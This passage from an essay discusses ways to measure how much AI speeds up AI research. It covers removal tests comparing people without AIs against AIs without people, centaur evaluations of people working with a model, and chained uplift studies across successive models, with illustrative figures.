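The result of a removal test depends on the company as well as the AI. Suppose two companies use the same AI, which gives each an M of 35. One still trains its engineers to read and write code, and its P is 40. The other stopped hiring junior engineers two years ago and lets AI write nearly everything, and its P is 25. The AI has reached parity at the second company but not at the first.

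This can easily happen. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to find errors. The second company could also have reached parity without its AIs becoming any more capable, either by laying off half its engineers, which lowers P, or by buying more chips for its AIs, which raises M.

Training new models might depend heavily on other AIs, as Greenblatt's reader suggested. In an extreme case, removing every AI would almost stop research, so P would be close to zero and AIs that could barely make progress alone would have reached parity.

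The length of the test matters too. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is plausible:

| Time since removal | People without AIs (P) | AIs without people (M) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 15 | 60 |
| One year | 45 | 30 |

The AIs pass a one-week test because the people are out of practice and the AIs are still working through plans that people made. They fail a one-year test because by then the people have relearned their skills and hired more staff, while the AIs have run out of good ideas. Greenblatt gives people six months to learn to use AI, so it would be fair to give them at least as long to learn to work without it.

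A removal test could avoid some of these problems by fixing the size of the staff, the computing budget and the adjustment period. The company could also go back to the AIs available on a stated date instead of giving up AI altogether. The test would then use a dated baseline again, with a company in place of the expert.

No company is likely to run the full test. Chan and colleagues propose measures that a company could track without removing anyone, such as researchers' use of time, the number of researchers, and the share of the research budget spent on capital rather than labour. They stress that no single measure is enough. The number of researchers might stay the same while their work changes completely, and spending on capital might rise because the company is training a larger model. These measures also describe how the company works with both people and AIs, and P and M have to be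 inferred.

### Tests that let people keep their AI

Researchers can test people with current AIs instead of estimating how a hypothetical future expert would perform. They can compare a model working alone with a person using the same model, or compare people using one model with people using its successor.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together. The proposal treats performance Y as a function of the AI's computing budget K and the minutes of human time L:

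Y = f(K, L).

Researchers would report the score for the person alone, f(0, L), for the AI alone, f(K, 0), and for the two together. They would also report how much each extra minute of human time adds.

That last number could be very informative. In year two of our 100-point example, the expert raised the AI's score from 70 to 82. Perhaps she got it to 78 in the first ten minutes and needed another 50 minutes to reach 82. Her rate would then have fallen from 0.8 points per minute to 0.08. An employer who saw only the total might hire an expert for every AI, even though one expert could add 48 points in an hour by spending ten minutes with each of six AIs, instead of 12 points by spending the whole hour with one.

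These evaluations are still rare. Stanford Digital Economy Lab blames their cost, the difficulty of reproducing results with people, and AI researchers' lack of experience in designing experiments. The score for the AI alone is also less clear-cut than it looks in the formula, because somebody has to write the AI's instructions and build the software it runs in. If that takes two hours, researchers have to decide whether to count them in L.

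Comparing people who use successive models should be easier to organise. Programmers who refuse to work without AI would probably agree to use last month's model. The work is also quicker, so it costs less. At $150 an hour, timing four people on each of 50 one-hour tasks would cost $30,000, compared with $1.2 million for tasks that take 40 hours without AI.

Linking the results would show how much faster people work than they did with the first model, without anyone having to use that model again. If each new model cuts the time a task takes by 30%, then after three new models the task takes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the original time, so people are about 2.9 times as fast.

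Errors in the measured saving compound in the same way. AI companies have good reason to train each model on the tasks people are doing at the time, so a test made of those tasks may overstate how much time the newest model saves. If the true saving were 20% per model instead of 30%, people would be only about twice as fast after three models. Later tests would also need new tasks as the old ones became trivial, and a speed-up on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

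Regular studies like these would still give forecasters data they badly lack. In the AI Futures Project's December model, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than METR's time horizons if someone had measured it well every six months for the past few years. He could then predict when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. He would need to predict separately when AI would match people's judgement about which experiments to run, because studies of coding speed don't measure that.
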